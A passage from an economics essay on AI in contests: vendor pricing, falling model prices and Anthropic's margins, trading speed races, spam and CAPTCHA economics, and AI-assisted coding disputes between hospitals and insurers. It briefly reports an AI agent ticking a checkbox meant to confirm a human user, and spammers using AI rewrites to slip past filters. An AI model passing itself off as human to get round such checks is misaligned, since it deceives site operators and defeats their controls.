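The vendor's profit is largest when p is about 3. A contestant that refused to buy would then net about 5.3, so each side will pay a fee of about 19.7 rather than refuse. The vendor sets the usage price well below 10 because a lower price makes each customer a stronger rival to the other, which makes refusing worse. At a price of 10 it could charge no fee. The lower price raises its spending on computing from 5 to 16.7, but the fees take most of what the contestants would have kept.

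The rows show that competition between vendors doesn't always help the contestants. If a single vendor charges only for usage, competition replaces its profit of 45 with 45 more of wasted computing, and the contestants still net 25 each. If the single vendor charges access fees, competition raises each contestant's net gain from 5.3 to 25. Contestants therefore benefit from competition mainly because it removes those fees. Total surplus, including the vendor's profit, is highest with a single vendor that charges a high usage price, at 95 out of 100, compared with 50 under competition.

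Selling below cost reduces the total surplus. If investors subsidised vendors so that a unit cost contestants 0.5 instead of 1, the contestants would buy 100 units between them. The computing would cost 100, as much as the whole prize, and the vendors would lose 50. The contestants would still net 25 each.

A vendor that could keep a promise to supply only one side would earn more than in any row of the table. With a usage price of 1, the only side with AI nets 82.6 and its rival nets 0.8. Each side would therefore bid up to 81.8 for exclusive access, compared with the 72.7 that the vendor earns by serving both. Once the exclusive deal was made, the excluded side would pay up to 24.2 for access, so the vendor would be just as tempted to break its promise here.

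### How good is the next-best alternative?

The access fee is high in this example because a customer who refuses to pay it has to rely on staff. Even a weaker AI model would be a better fallback. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to use, so companies can run them without paying the developer. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several performance measures.

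The faster costs fall, the more that lag matters. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, an alternative three months behind costs about 1.9 times as much for the same result, one six months behind about 3.6 times as much, and one a year behind nearly 13 times as much. In the example, a contestant would therefore be better off with staff at 10 than with an alternative a year behind.

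These multiples can stand in for the cost of the fallback, although benchmark questions are not appeals or job applications. If one vendor has the best model, charges both a usage price and a fee, and sets them to earn as much as possible, the results are:

| Best alternative | Its cost per unit | Each contestant nets | Vendor's profit | Computing used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 5.3 | 72.7 | 16.7 |
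| Model six months behind | 3.6 | 10.6 | 50.0 | 28.7 |
| Model three months behind | 1.9 | 16.3 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Equally good model | 1 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

As the alternative gets better, the vendor's profit falls. A bit more than half of what it loses goes to the contestants, and the rest is spent on extra computing.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that open models are much of a threat to the leading developers, because leading models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance as well as smarter (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). The open model in the table may therefore be only months behind in ability and still cost several times as much for the same work. But a contestant may not need the best model. Where extra effort soon stops helping, as it may with appeals, a year-old model may be a good enough fallback.

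### Prices and margins in 2026

AI prices have fallen extremely fast by some measures. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that they have fallen 13-fold a year, about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

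The 13-fold fall in usage prices is strong evidence against a single vendor that sets its usage price just below the cost of staff. Such a vendor would have no reason to cut its price when computing got cheaper, and wages have not fallen 13-fold. The fall is weaker evidence against a vendor that also charges access fees. Cheaper usage lets that vendor raise the fee, so it would pass on part of a fall in computing costs.

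The prices customers pay have fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and matched them to benchmark scores. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year, still far slower than 13-fold. Part of the difference is that Roodman measures the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks posted prices across the market. Zhu's estimate is also fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by about two-thirds.

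Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length use more tokens. We would expect this in a contest, because if tokens get cheaper and both sides buy more, the bill for a dispute can stay the same. But many of the tasks behind Zhu's figures don't involve contests, and people may be buying longer reasoning because it gives them better answers.

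Margins are a more direct test. A vendor's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. In the example, a single vendor with a price of 10 and a computing cost of 1 would have a margin of 90%, and competing vendors would have none. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic's gross margin was 40% in 2025. On revenue of $4.5 billion, this implies that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on computing to answer requests.

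For 2026 the best source is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October and amended in November. According to the research firm Sacra, third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times all spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. That spending includes training new models, so the computing used to serve customers cost less than 58 cents per dollar of revenue. This leaves a margin of at least 42%, and perhaps much higher, before payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude, which Anthropic has not published.

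Anthropic has not published how many tokens it sold or its revenue and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, want regulators to require this, as they already require oil producers to report the average price and production cost of a barrel. With those figures, we could put an actual markup into the table. Without them, a reasonable guess is a markup between 1.7 and a few times cost, which puts the leading developers between the competitive case and the single vendor with a usage price.

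The access-fee case fits model developers less well. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, and its customers can leave at any time even though it has committed itself to years of computing costs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A customer who can switch to a similar model next month won't pay much just for access. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, so it may not charge everything it could. Firms that sell a tool for a particular contest may be closer to the access-fee case, because they know what losing would cost their customers and can set a subscription price accordingly.

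PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders fund the difference. If so, contestants who use these models are in the subsidised version of the example, where extra computing uses up investors' money as well as part of the prize. The same analysis credits Anthropic's success to the value of its models, and the company's margins suggest that many customers pay extra for a stronger model. Such a premium is natural in a contest, since a slightly weaker model may lose to a rival's slightly stronger one.

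A developer with a healthy margin may not keep the money. In 2025 Anthropic's gross profit was about $1.8 billion, but it spent about $4.1 billion on training models. Developers compete to have the best model, and that contest can use up the profits they make from other people's contests. The spending isn't all waste, because better models have many uses besides disputes. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 15% in the third, according to Nolan.

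A developer's cost for processing one more appeal is also hard to determine. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline because it contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead and pays whether or not customers use it. When it has spare capacity, an extra appeal costs almost nothing to process. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic was short of capacity and spent $5 billion on expensive short-notice computing. During such shortages, the computing that a hospital and an insurer use to argue with each other is unavailable to other customers.

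### Stock exchanges and the race for speed

The best-measured example of a vendor supplying both sides of a contest is a stock exchange. When news moves the price of a share, offers to trade at the old price stay on the exchange for a tiny fraction of a second. Some traders race to accept those offers while the firms that posted them race to cancel. Both sides pay the exchange to place their computers next to its own and for its fastest data feeds. If everyone gets faster by the same amount, nobody gains an advantage.

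Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the size of these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data omits attempts to trade or cancel that arrived too late, so they used the exchange's full record of messages for 43 trading days in 2015. They identified races in this record and estimated what each was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

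"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. A typical race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can move, but together the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of everything they traded, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. Extended to share markets worldwide, the estimated prize is about $5 billion a year. Ending the races would cut the cost of trading by an estimated 17%, so the bill falls largely on investors who take no part in them.

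Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate that the main American exchange groups earned roughly $1 billion in 2018 from selling fast connections and data. The exchanges compete hard for trades, and their average trading fee is only about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side. They don't compete in the same way on speed, because each exchange is the only seller of places next to its own computers.

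If about half of the $5 billion worldwide prize is in the United States, the exchanges take roughly two-fifths of the American part. This rough estimate is probably too high, since many data customers aren't racing. The rest goes to the trading firms' profits and to their spending on staff, equipment and faster links between cities. According to the theory, an exchange can't take everything, because trading firms that found its speed services too expensive could move to another exchange.

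As in the invented example, exchanges charge close to cost where customers can easily switch and take a large part of the prize where they can't. The leading AI developers have less pricing power than an exchange, because a hospital can write its appeal with any good model. A company that runs the place where a contest happens has pricing power closer to an exchange's. For example, a hiring platform could sell AI to both applicants and employers, and neither could get the same advantage on that platform from anyone else.

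## What do spam and CAPTCHAs show about cheap attack and costly defence?

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is a contest in which each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing and most of the cost falls on people who never chose to compete. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Every dollar of their revenue therefore cost other people about $100.

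The revenue figure is based on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' networks and watched what they did. The cost figure covers people's time and firms' spending on keeping spam out. $20 billion a year is about $83 for each of roughly 240 million American internet users, or half a minute a day at $25 an hour. That seems plausible, and other authors often cite $50 billion.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is too low in one respect, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. On the other side, Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some recipients want commercial spam. They treat the honest kind as a form of advertising and propose a separate open channel for it. The $200 million in revenue does leave out what buyers gain from their purchases, but they would have to value those purchases at about a hundred times the price to offset the $20 billion in costs.

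In the theoretical contests described earlier, contestants never knowingly spend more than the prize is worth to them, because they would do better to drop out. That limit applies only to people who decide how much to spend. Spammers don't pay for the time their recipients lose, so they have no reason to limit it.

### How many messages it takes to make a sale

In 2008 a team of computer scientists measured how often spam led to sales. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed some of its messages so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Visitors to the copied pharmacy could fill a basket but got an error page at the checkout. The team counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

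| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Messages that receiving mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| People who visited the site | 10,522 |
| People who tried to buy | 28 |

The pharmacy spam produced one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The team controlled only about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole network may have earned around $7,000 a day from pharmacy spam, though this estimate is extrapolated from 28 orders.

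Filters explain much of the loss. On the team's own test accounts, Gmail put about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, and Hotmail put none there. Spam had sold far more per message a few years earlier. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, used press reports to estimate a response rate of about 0.003%, or one sale per 33,000 messages. Storm needed about 370 times as many messages per sale. Different products and worse address lists account for some of that gap, so filters don't explain all of it.

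A spammer's cost per sale is the cost of a message multiplied by the number of messages needed. If a filter lets through one message in 100 instead of one in 10, each sale costs ten times as much. In 2008, spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, a Storm sale would have cost about $990 to generate and brought in about $98, so filters had made spam unprofitable for anyone who had to pay someone else to send it. The campaign made sense only if the people behind the pharmacy also ran the network, and the researchers thought they probably did.

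The spammers who remained sent more. Spam made up about 65% of email in mid-2004, according to a filtering company that Laurie and Clayton cite, and 88% in 2010, according to Rao and Reiley.

The Storm figures also help explain why the ratio of costs to revenue is so high. Receiving servers accepted about 3 million messages for each sale. If 3% reached an inbox and each of those took five seconds to recognise and delete, recipients would have lost 123 hours, worth about $3,000 at $25 an hour, for one $98 order.

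### Who paid for the filters, and who profited

Email providers and employers paid for most of the filtering. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average user was sent about 80 spam messages and 45 real ones a day in 2004. The best commercial filters cut the spam to about three messages a day. An unfiltered inbox was close to useless, so customers had no good alternative to buying a filter, and selling filters was a good business.

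In 2011, *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, described a multi-billion-dollar anti-spam industry. Even at $2 billion, the industry would have taken in ten times as much as the spammers and their merchants did. Much of that money paid for engineers and servers, and the rest was profit. None of this spending would have been necessary without spam, although Rao and Reiley point out that spam would have done much more damage without the filters.

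Filtering costs little per message because defenders can share it. Of the Storm computers that reported back to the researchers, 81% appeared on a single public list of known spam sources. Those listed after they started sending were typically added within an hour and a half. Any mail server could consult the list, so one detection protected many recipients. Competition among webmail companies gave most individuals filtering at no separate charge. Attackers don't get the same saving, because each of them has to get past the shared filter.

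Suppliers to the attackers earned much less. In 2004, the market price for sending a million messages was around $50, and anyone with access to enough hijacked computers could offer the service.

### Why senders still don't pay

If spam exists because sending is nearly free, an obvious response is to charge for it. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer would check the answer, with far less work needed to check than to solve. A person sending a few messages would hardly notice, but a spammer sending millions would run out of processing time.

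The best-known version is Adam Back's hashcash, from 1997. The sender's computer tries different numbers until one, put through a standard scrambling function with the recipient's address and the date, produces a result that starts with enough zeros. The only way to find such a number is trial and error. Because the address and date are part of the calculation, a spammer can't reuse one answer for a million recipients.

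Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer costs about $1 a day to run. If advertisers pay 0.005 cents a message, the spammer has to send 20,000 messages a day from each computer to break even, and a puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds limits it to about that number. But Laurie and Clayton thought that if the puzzle made spam scarce, the price could return to its earlier high of 0.1 cents. They also allowed for the spammer to earn $1 a day per machine on top of the running cost. The limit then has to be 2,000 messages a day, or 43 seconds each.

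Spammers also use stolen computing power. If a million hijacked machines were solving puzzles in the background, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require each message's puzzle to take 346 seconds, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day.

An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 250 leaves room for only four times the average. The limit of 2,000 would allow 33 times the average, but spammers would buy machines that solve the puzzles up to four times faster, which reduces the margin to eight times. Laurie and Clayton checked these margins against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Counted daily, the limits would have stopped 0.6% to 1.6% of customers from sending all their legitimate email. Counted hourly, which matters for people who switch on a computer just to send their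 mail, they would have stopped 5% to 13%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every message could not work, because it would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest and dishonest senders.

Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, replied that only senders of suspected spam should have to solve a proof-of-work puzzle. This spares most honest senders, but it needs a filter to flag the suspected spam, and a filter that can identify spam could delete it instead. The puzzle would therefore help mainly with messages the filter is unsure about.

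Charging real money would affect the surplus differently, because a fee goes to whoever collects it, while the cost of computing a puzzle is all dissipation. In their talk slides, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would raise $91 billion a year and noted that phone companies would love it. That is more than four times Rao and Reiley's estimate of what spam cost Americans, although the $91 billion is a worldwide figure. Honest senders would have paid a new vendor much more than they stood to save in the United States.

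Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a cheaper arrangement, the attention bond, in the mid-2000s. A stranger who writes to you puts up a small sum, which you can keep if the message wasted your time. Honest senders would usually get their money back, so it would cost them little. But it needs a payment system that senders and recipients all use, and nobody gains much by joining before most others have. Like the puzzles, it is also vulnerable to hijacked computers, because the hijacker can put up the owner's money. Rao and Reiley point out that proposals for ending spam tend to ignore how spammers would adapt.

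### What AI has changed about spam

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated how much spam AI writes. They used hundreds of thousands of malicious or unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain who wrote a given email, so they tested their detection software on messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, to see how often it misclassified human writing as AI-written. By April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of the spam, but only about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

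AI has changed the wording of spam more than the method. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but were no more urgent in tone. Many were reworded copies of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing versions to see which got past filters and won more clicks. Hao told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect. If so, the 51% may be too low, because the sample contains only messages that Barracuda caught. Barracuda sells email filters, so it has an interest in the subject, though the academic co-authors and published method partly offset this.

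The volume of spam has not risen sharply. Kaspersky (2026), another security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email as spam in 2025, about half the share that Rao and Reiley reported for 2010. The two figures come from firms with different customers, but a large rise would probably still show up.

A rough calculation suggests why AI made so little difference to ordinary spam. If a model wrote a different 200-token message for every recipient at 40 cents per million tokens, a million messages would cost $80 to write, about as much as they cost to send in 2008. At Storm's response rate, this would add nearly $1,000 to the cost of each $98 sale. Writing was never a large part of a spammer's costs, because one text served millions of recipients. Rewording that text a few hundred times costs almost nothing, which fits the copies that Barracuda found.

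The calculation changes when a single success is worth a lot. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that August, with signs of AI help, which sought payments of nearly $50,000 from companies. One such payment would cover the writing of more than 600 million unique messages at the price above. In an experiment with 7,700 people, emails that a model had tailored to each recipient also got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The number of reported phishing email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from APWG, an industry group. Part of the variation may come from mail systems that block people from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG.

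### CAPTCHAs and the people paid to solve them

Spammers also wanted free email accounts, and websites tried to stop programs from opening them in bulk. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell people from programs, such as a picture of distorted letters to type out. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues argued that the tests would be useful whether or not programs could pass them. They would protect websites until someone wrote a program that could pass, and that person would have solved a hard problem in AI.

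Programs began to beat CAPTCHAs almost at once. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published one that passed a CAPTCHA then used by Yahoo 92% of the time. Designers added more distortion, which made the tests harder for people too. Elie Bursztein and colleagues (2010) collected answers to more than 318,000 CAPTCHAs and found that people took 9.8 seconds on average to solve an image CAPTCHA. Three people shown the same image all gave the same answer only 71% of the time.

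Attackers could also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Marti Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight solving services, which charged $1 to $20 per thousand. Workers in low-wage countries typed the answers, usually within about 15 seconds, and got roughly nine in ten right. Their pay had fallen from around $10 per thousand in 2007 to as little as 50 cents, which is 18 cents an hour at ten seconds a test.

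Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA stops an attacker only if a successful attempt is worth less than the cost of an answer, which was about a tenth of a cent at the cheapest service. A genuine user who spends ten seconds on the test loses about 7 cents' worth of time at $25 an hour, so each attempt cost honest users around 70 times as much as it cost an attacker. Laurie and Clayton had rejected email puzzles because the honest sender's margin was only four or eight times, and by the same standard CAPTCHAs favoured the attacker.

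CAPTCHAs may still have been worth having. Getting one solved cost a tenth of a cent, while spam earned about $8 per million messages in 2008, so a site that demanded a CAPTCHA for every message would have stopped that kind of spam. But sites mostly asked for one when a user opened an account, and an account can send many messages.

### Machines overtake people

By 2023 attackers no longer needed to hire people to solve CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) compared published results for programs with those of 1,400 people, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular websites.

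| Test | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds, 50–84% correct | Under 1 second, 99.8% correct |
| Google's reCAPTCHA, choosing images | 15–26 seconds, 81% correct | 17.5 seconds, 85% correct |
| hCaptcha, choosing images | 18–32 seconds, 71–81% correct | 14.9 seconds, 98% correct |

The comparison is imperfect because the programs' results come from different studies and some programs were tuned to a single test. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on Google's image test, up from about 70% for earlier programs.

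General-purpose AI agents, which operate a web browser on a user's behalf, were slower to catch up. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of newer puzzle, many of which take several steps. People solved 93% of the puzzles, while the best agent solved 40%. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since then, so 40% is probably a lower bound for current agents. In July 2025, users saw OpenAI's ChatGPT agent tick a checkbox meant to confirm that the user was human.

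CAPTCHA answers were still cheap for attackers in 2025, when solving services advertised answers to Google's tests at roughly $1 to $3 per thousand. Google charged large websites $1 per thousand checks beyond a free allowance. Both sides therefore paid a fraction of a cent per test, but the website also paid to check its genuine visitors. If 99 visitors in 100 are genuine, the website pays for 100 checks for each answer an attacker buys.

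### Who gained from the users' time

Tests that take users' time can produce something useful for their owners. Von Ahn's next project, reCAPTCHA, showed people two words from scanned books, one of which had already been identified. If a user typed that word correctly, the system accepted their answer for the other. In a 2008 article in *Science*, he and his colleagues reported that users had correctly deciphered more than 440 million words in about a year, the equivalent of roughly 17,600 books. Google bought the project in 2009 and later switched to photographs, asking people to pick out objects such as street signs. Their answers can also serve as training data for image recognition.

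Users took about 1.2 billion tests to decipher those 440 million words from the books. At ten seconds each, the tests took 3.3 million hours, so users deciphered about 130 words an hour, while a competent typist can copy 3,000. But if the websites needed a test anyway, the time wasn't wasted, because users would otherwise have typed letters of no use to anybody.

Estimates of the total time people spend on CAPTCHAs depend on the assumptions. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and was introducing an alternative to CAPTCHAs, calculated in 2021 that humanity spends about 500 years a day on them. It assumed that 4.6 billion internet users each see one every ten days and take 32 seconds to solve it. A guess of one every twenty days would have halved the figure.

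Searles and two colleagues estimated in *Dazed & Confused* (2024) that people spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA over 13 years, which is worth $6.1 billion at about $7.50 an hour. They also estimated that Google's collection of labelled images could be worth $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion each time it was sold, and that tracking cookies might have earned the company $888 billion. The cookie figure is hard to believe, since it is about half of all Google's revenue in the period, and the image figure assumes a sale that nobody has reported. The $6.1 billion figure is more reliable. It is the value of time that users had no choice about spending, while attackers could buy answers for a tenth of a cent.

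### What is replacing the tests

Many websites now try to recognise people without asking them anything. Since 2018 Google's reCAPTCHA has offered sites a score from 0 to 1 based on a visitor's behaviour, and each site decides how to respond to a low score. Cloudflare's Turnstile, launched in 2022, runs checks in the visitor's browser and usually shows no puzzle. These methods save honest users' time, but they need information about visitors, and someone with an unusual browser or strict privacy settings may score badly without learning why.

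With device attestation, the maker of a phone or computer vouches that a request comes from a genuine device. Apple added a form of it in 2022 that lets websites skip the CAPTCHA without learning who the user is. An attacker who wants a thousand identities then needs a thousand devices, which cost far more than a thousand CAPTCHA answers. But this turns device makers into gatekeepers. Google proposed something similar for web browsers in 2023 and dropped it after rival browser makers and others objected. Attackers can also run automated programs on genuine devices or hijack other people's.

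In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a payment scheme narrower than the email schemes. It lets websites charge AI companies each time their programs fetch a page, with Cloudflare handling the money. People read for free, so the charge avoids the problem that made the email puzzles fail. But it only works on programs that identify themselves, and operators who want to avoid the charge have an incentive to disguise their programs as people.

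Proof of personhood gives each person only one credential. A person enrols once, perhaps by showing a passport or having their eyes scanned. They can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential, using cryptography that doesn't reveal which one. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Microsoft, make the case for this approach and argue that several organisations should issue the credentials, because a single issuer would hold too much power. An honest user spends time enrolling only once, while an attacker has to obtain another person's credential for every extra account.

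The attacker's cost depends on how readily people sell or rent their credentials. The largest project of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and has given many of them a cryptocurrency in return. Press reports in 2023 described a black market where its credentials sold for around $30 or less. That is still tens of thousands of times the price of a CAPTCHA answer, so a website that allowed only one account per credential would be much harder to flood. A drawback is that World collects biometric data, and regulators in Spain, Kenya and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop scanning people.

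### Firms with a stake on both sides

Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, in 2019, the year he became chief executive of OpenAI. OpenAI sells agents that browse websites, and the better they imitate people, the more websites need proof that a visitor is human. Altman can therefore gain from both the agents and the proof World provides, but I know of no public evidence that OpenAI has designed its agents to help World.

 

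Google sells reCAPTCHA to websites and Gemini models to developers of agents. Cloudflare blocks unwanted programs and also hosts tools for building agents. Intuition Machines, the company behind hCaptcha, has sold AI developers the image labels that users produce while proving they are human, so its tests have helped train the kind of software they are meant to keep out. Unlike the arms dealer in Vesperoni's model, these companies also help set the rules, by deciding which visitors count as legitimate. A company that sells agents and also runs the checks could let its own agents through and stop a rival's, which would make its agents worth more to customers without improving them.

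## What is happening between hospitals and insurers?

Hospitals and insurers in the United States are the best-documented case of two contestants using AI against each other. Unlike people who receive spam, both choose how much to spend on the contest, and each publishes figures on what the other costs it.

### How treatment becomes a payment

Insurers pay hospitals according to standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which staff assign from the record of a patient's treatment. A hospital stay falls into a diagnosis-related group, and for many groups the insurer pays more if the patient had complications or other illnesses. Staff give a doctor's visit a level from 1 to 5, and the insurer pays more for higher levels. The insurer can pay the claim, reduce it or deny it, and the hospital can appeal. If the insurer requires prior authorisation, the two sides can also argue before the treatment.

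| Step | AI used by the hospital or doctor | AI used by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Fills in forms and drafts the medical justification | Sorts requests and recommends decisions |
| Documentation | Listens to the visit and writes the note | None |
| Coding | Searches the record for billable diagnoses | None |
| Claim review | Checks the claim before it goes out | Flags, reduces or rejects claims |
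| Appeal | Picks the denials worth appealing and drafts letters | Assembles the file for a reviewer |

Every large health system in a recent survey was adopting AI for documentation, such as the "AI scribes" that listen to a visit, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop of insurers, hospitals, vendors and officials. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), a brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues based on their January article in *Health Affairs*, reports that 37% of large insurers used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims in 2024. These rates are a better guide to disputes than the 84% of insurers that use AI for any purpose.

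### The insurers' estimates

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gave the first public estimate of what AI-assisted coding costs insurers. The association, a federation of 31 insurers with more than 100 million members, estimated that AI coding tools might account for about $663 million of inpatient spending. It also tentatively linked at least another $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding.

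The association's analysts explained part of the method in an issue brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). They studied inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025 at insurers with about 62 million members. They measured the share of stays that hospitals coded as complex, then compared actual spending with what insurers would have paid if that share had not changed. The share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others. Inpatient costs per member grew about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and the analysts attributed about a fifth of that growth to heavier coding.

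They then checked whether treatment had changed too. Acute posthemorrhagic anaemia is a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, and doctors often treat it with a transfusion. The analysts compared hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% among maternity patients with all the others:

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
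| Anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

About half of the rise in diagnoses at the fast-growing hospitals only brought them level with the others, so they may have been missing cases before. The other half took them well past the others, and transfusions rose by much less than diagnoses.

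One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of admissions. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence that some of the new codes are wrong, but it comes from one extreme outlier, and the insurer ran the audit.

The headline dollar figures are less well supported. The brief contains neither the $663 million nor the $1.67 billion figure, and it covers no outpatient claims. It estimates $22 million for the anaemia diagnosis over the study period, but the association's web page describes that amount as the cost of one year.

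The association's second study, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), came out in September. It reported that heavier inpatient coding in 2024 and 2025 had cost member insurers $942 million more than coding at the 2023 level would have. Secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for the stay, accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage rose 55% and those of excess acid in the body rose 33%. The $942 million works out to less than $5 per year for each of the insurers' more than 100 million members.

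### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), a fact sheet from August, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the disputed codes, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing also can't explain much of a change among women giving birth.

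The fact sheet also lists changes in the coding rules, which could account for part of the general rise. But these changes apply to every hospital, so they don't easily explain why the rise was so much larger at a tenth of hospitals.

The hospitals' association has a better argument about the insurers' own conduct. Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal programme for older people, do the coding themselves, and the government pays them more for sicker members. The fact sheet cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient has, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Insurers therefore seem to code as aggressively as hospitals when coding raises their own income.

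Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) argues in its *Payer study* (2026) that a missing transfusion doesn't invalidate an anaemia diagnosis, because doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or observation. That is a good answer to the transfusion figures but not to the audit, which compared diagnoses with patients' charts.

Billing vendors make a similar case. They say the tools correct years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives this some support, finding that visits had shifted towards higher-paying codes at six large health systems that use AI scribes. Its researchers thought more complete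 notes were the likely reason and, according to HFMA, doubted that fraud could explain the same shift at unrelated health systems.

Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the insurers' association, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" in the September findings, but she thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

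### How much of the rise is due to AI?

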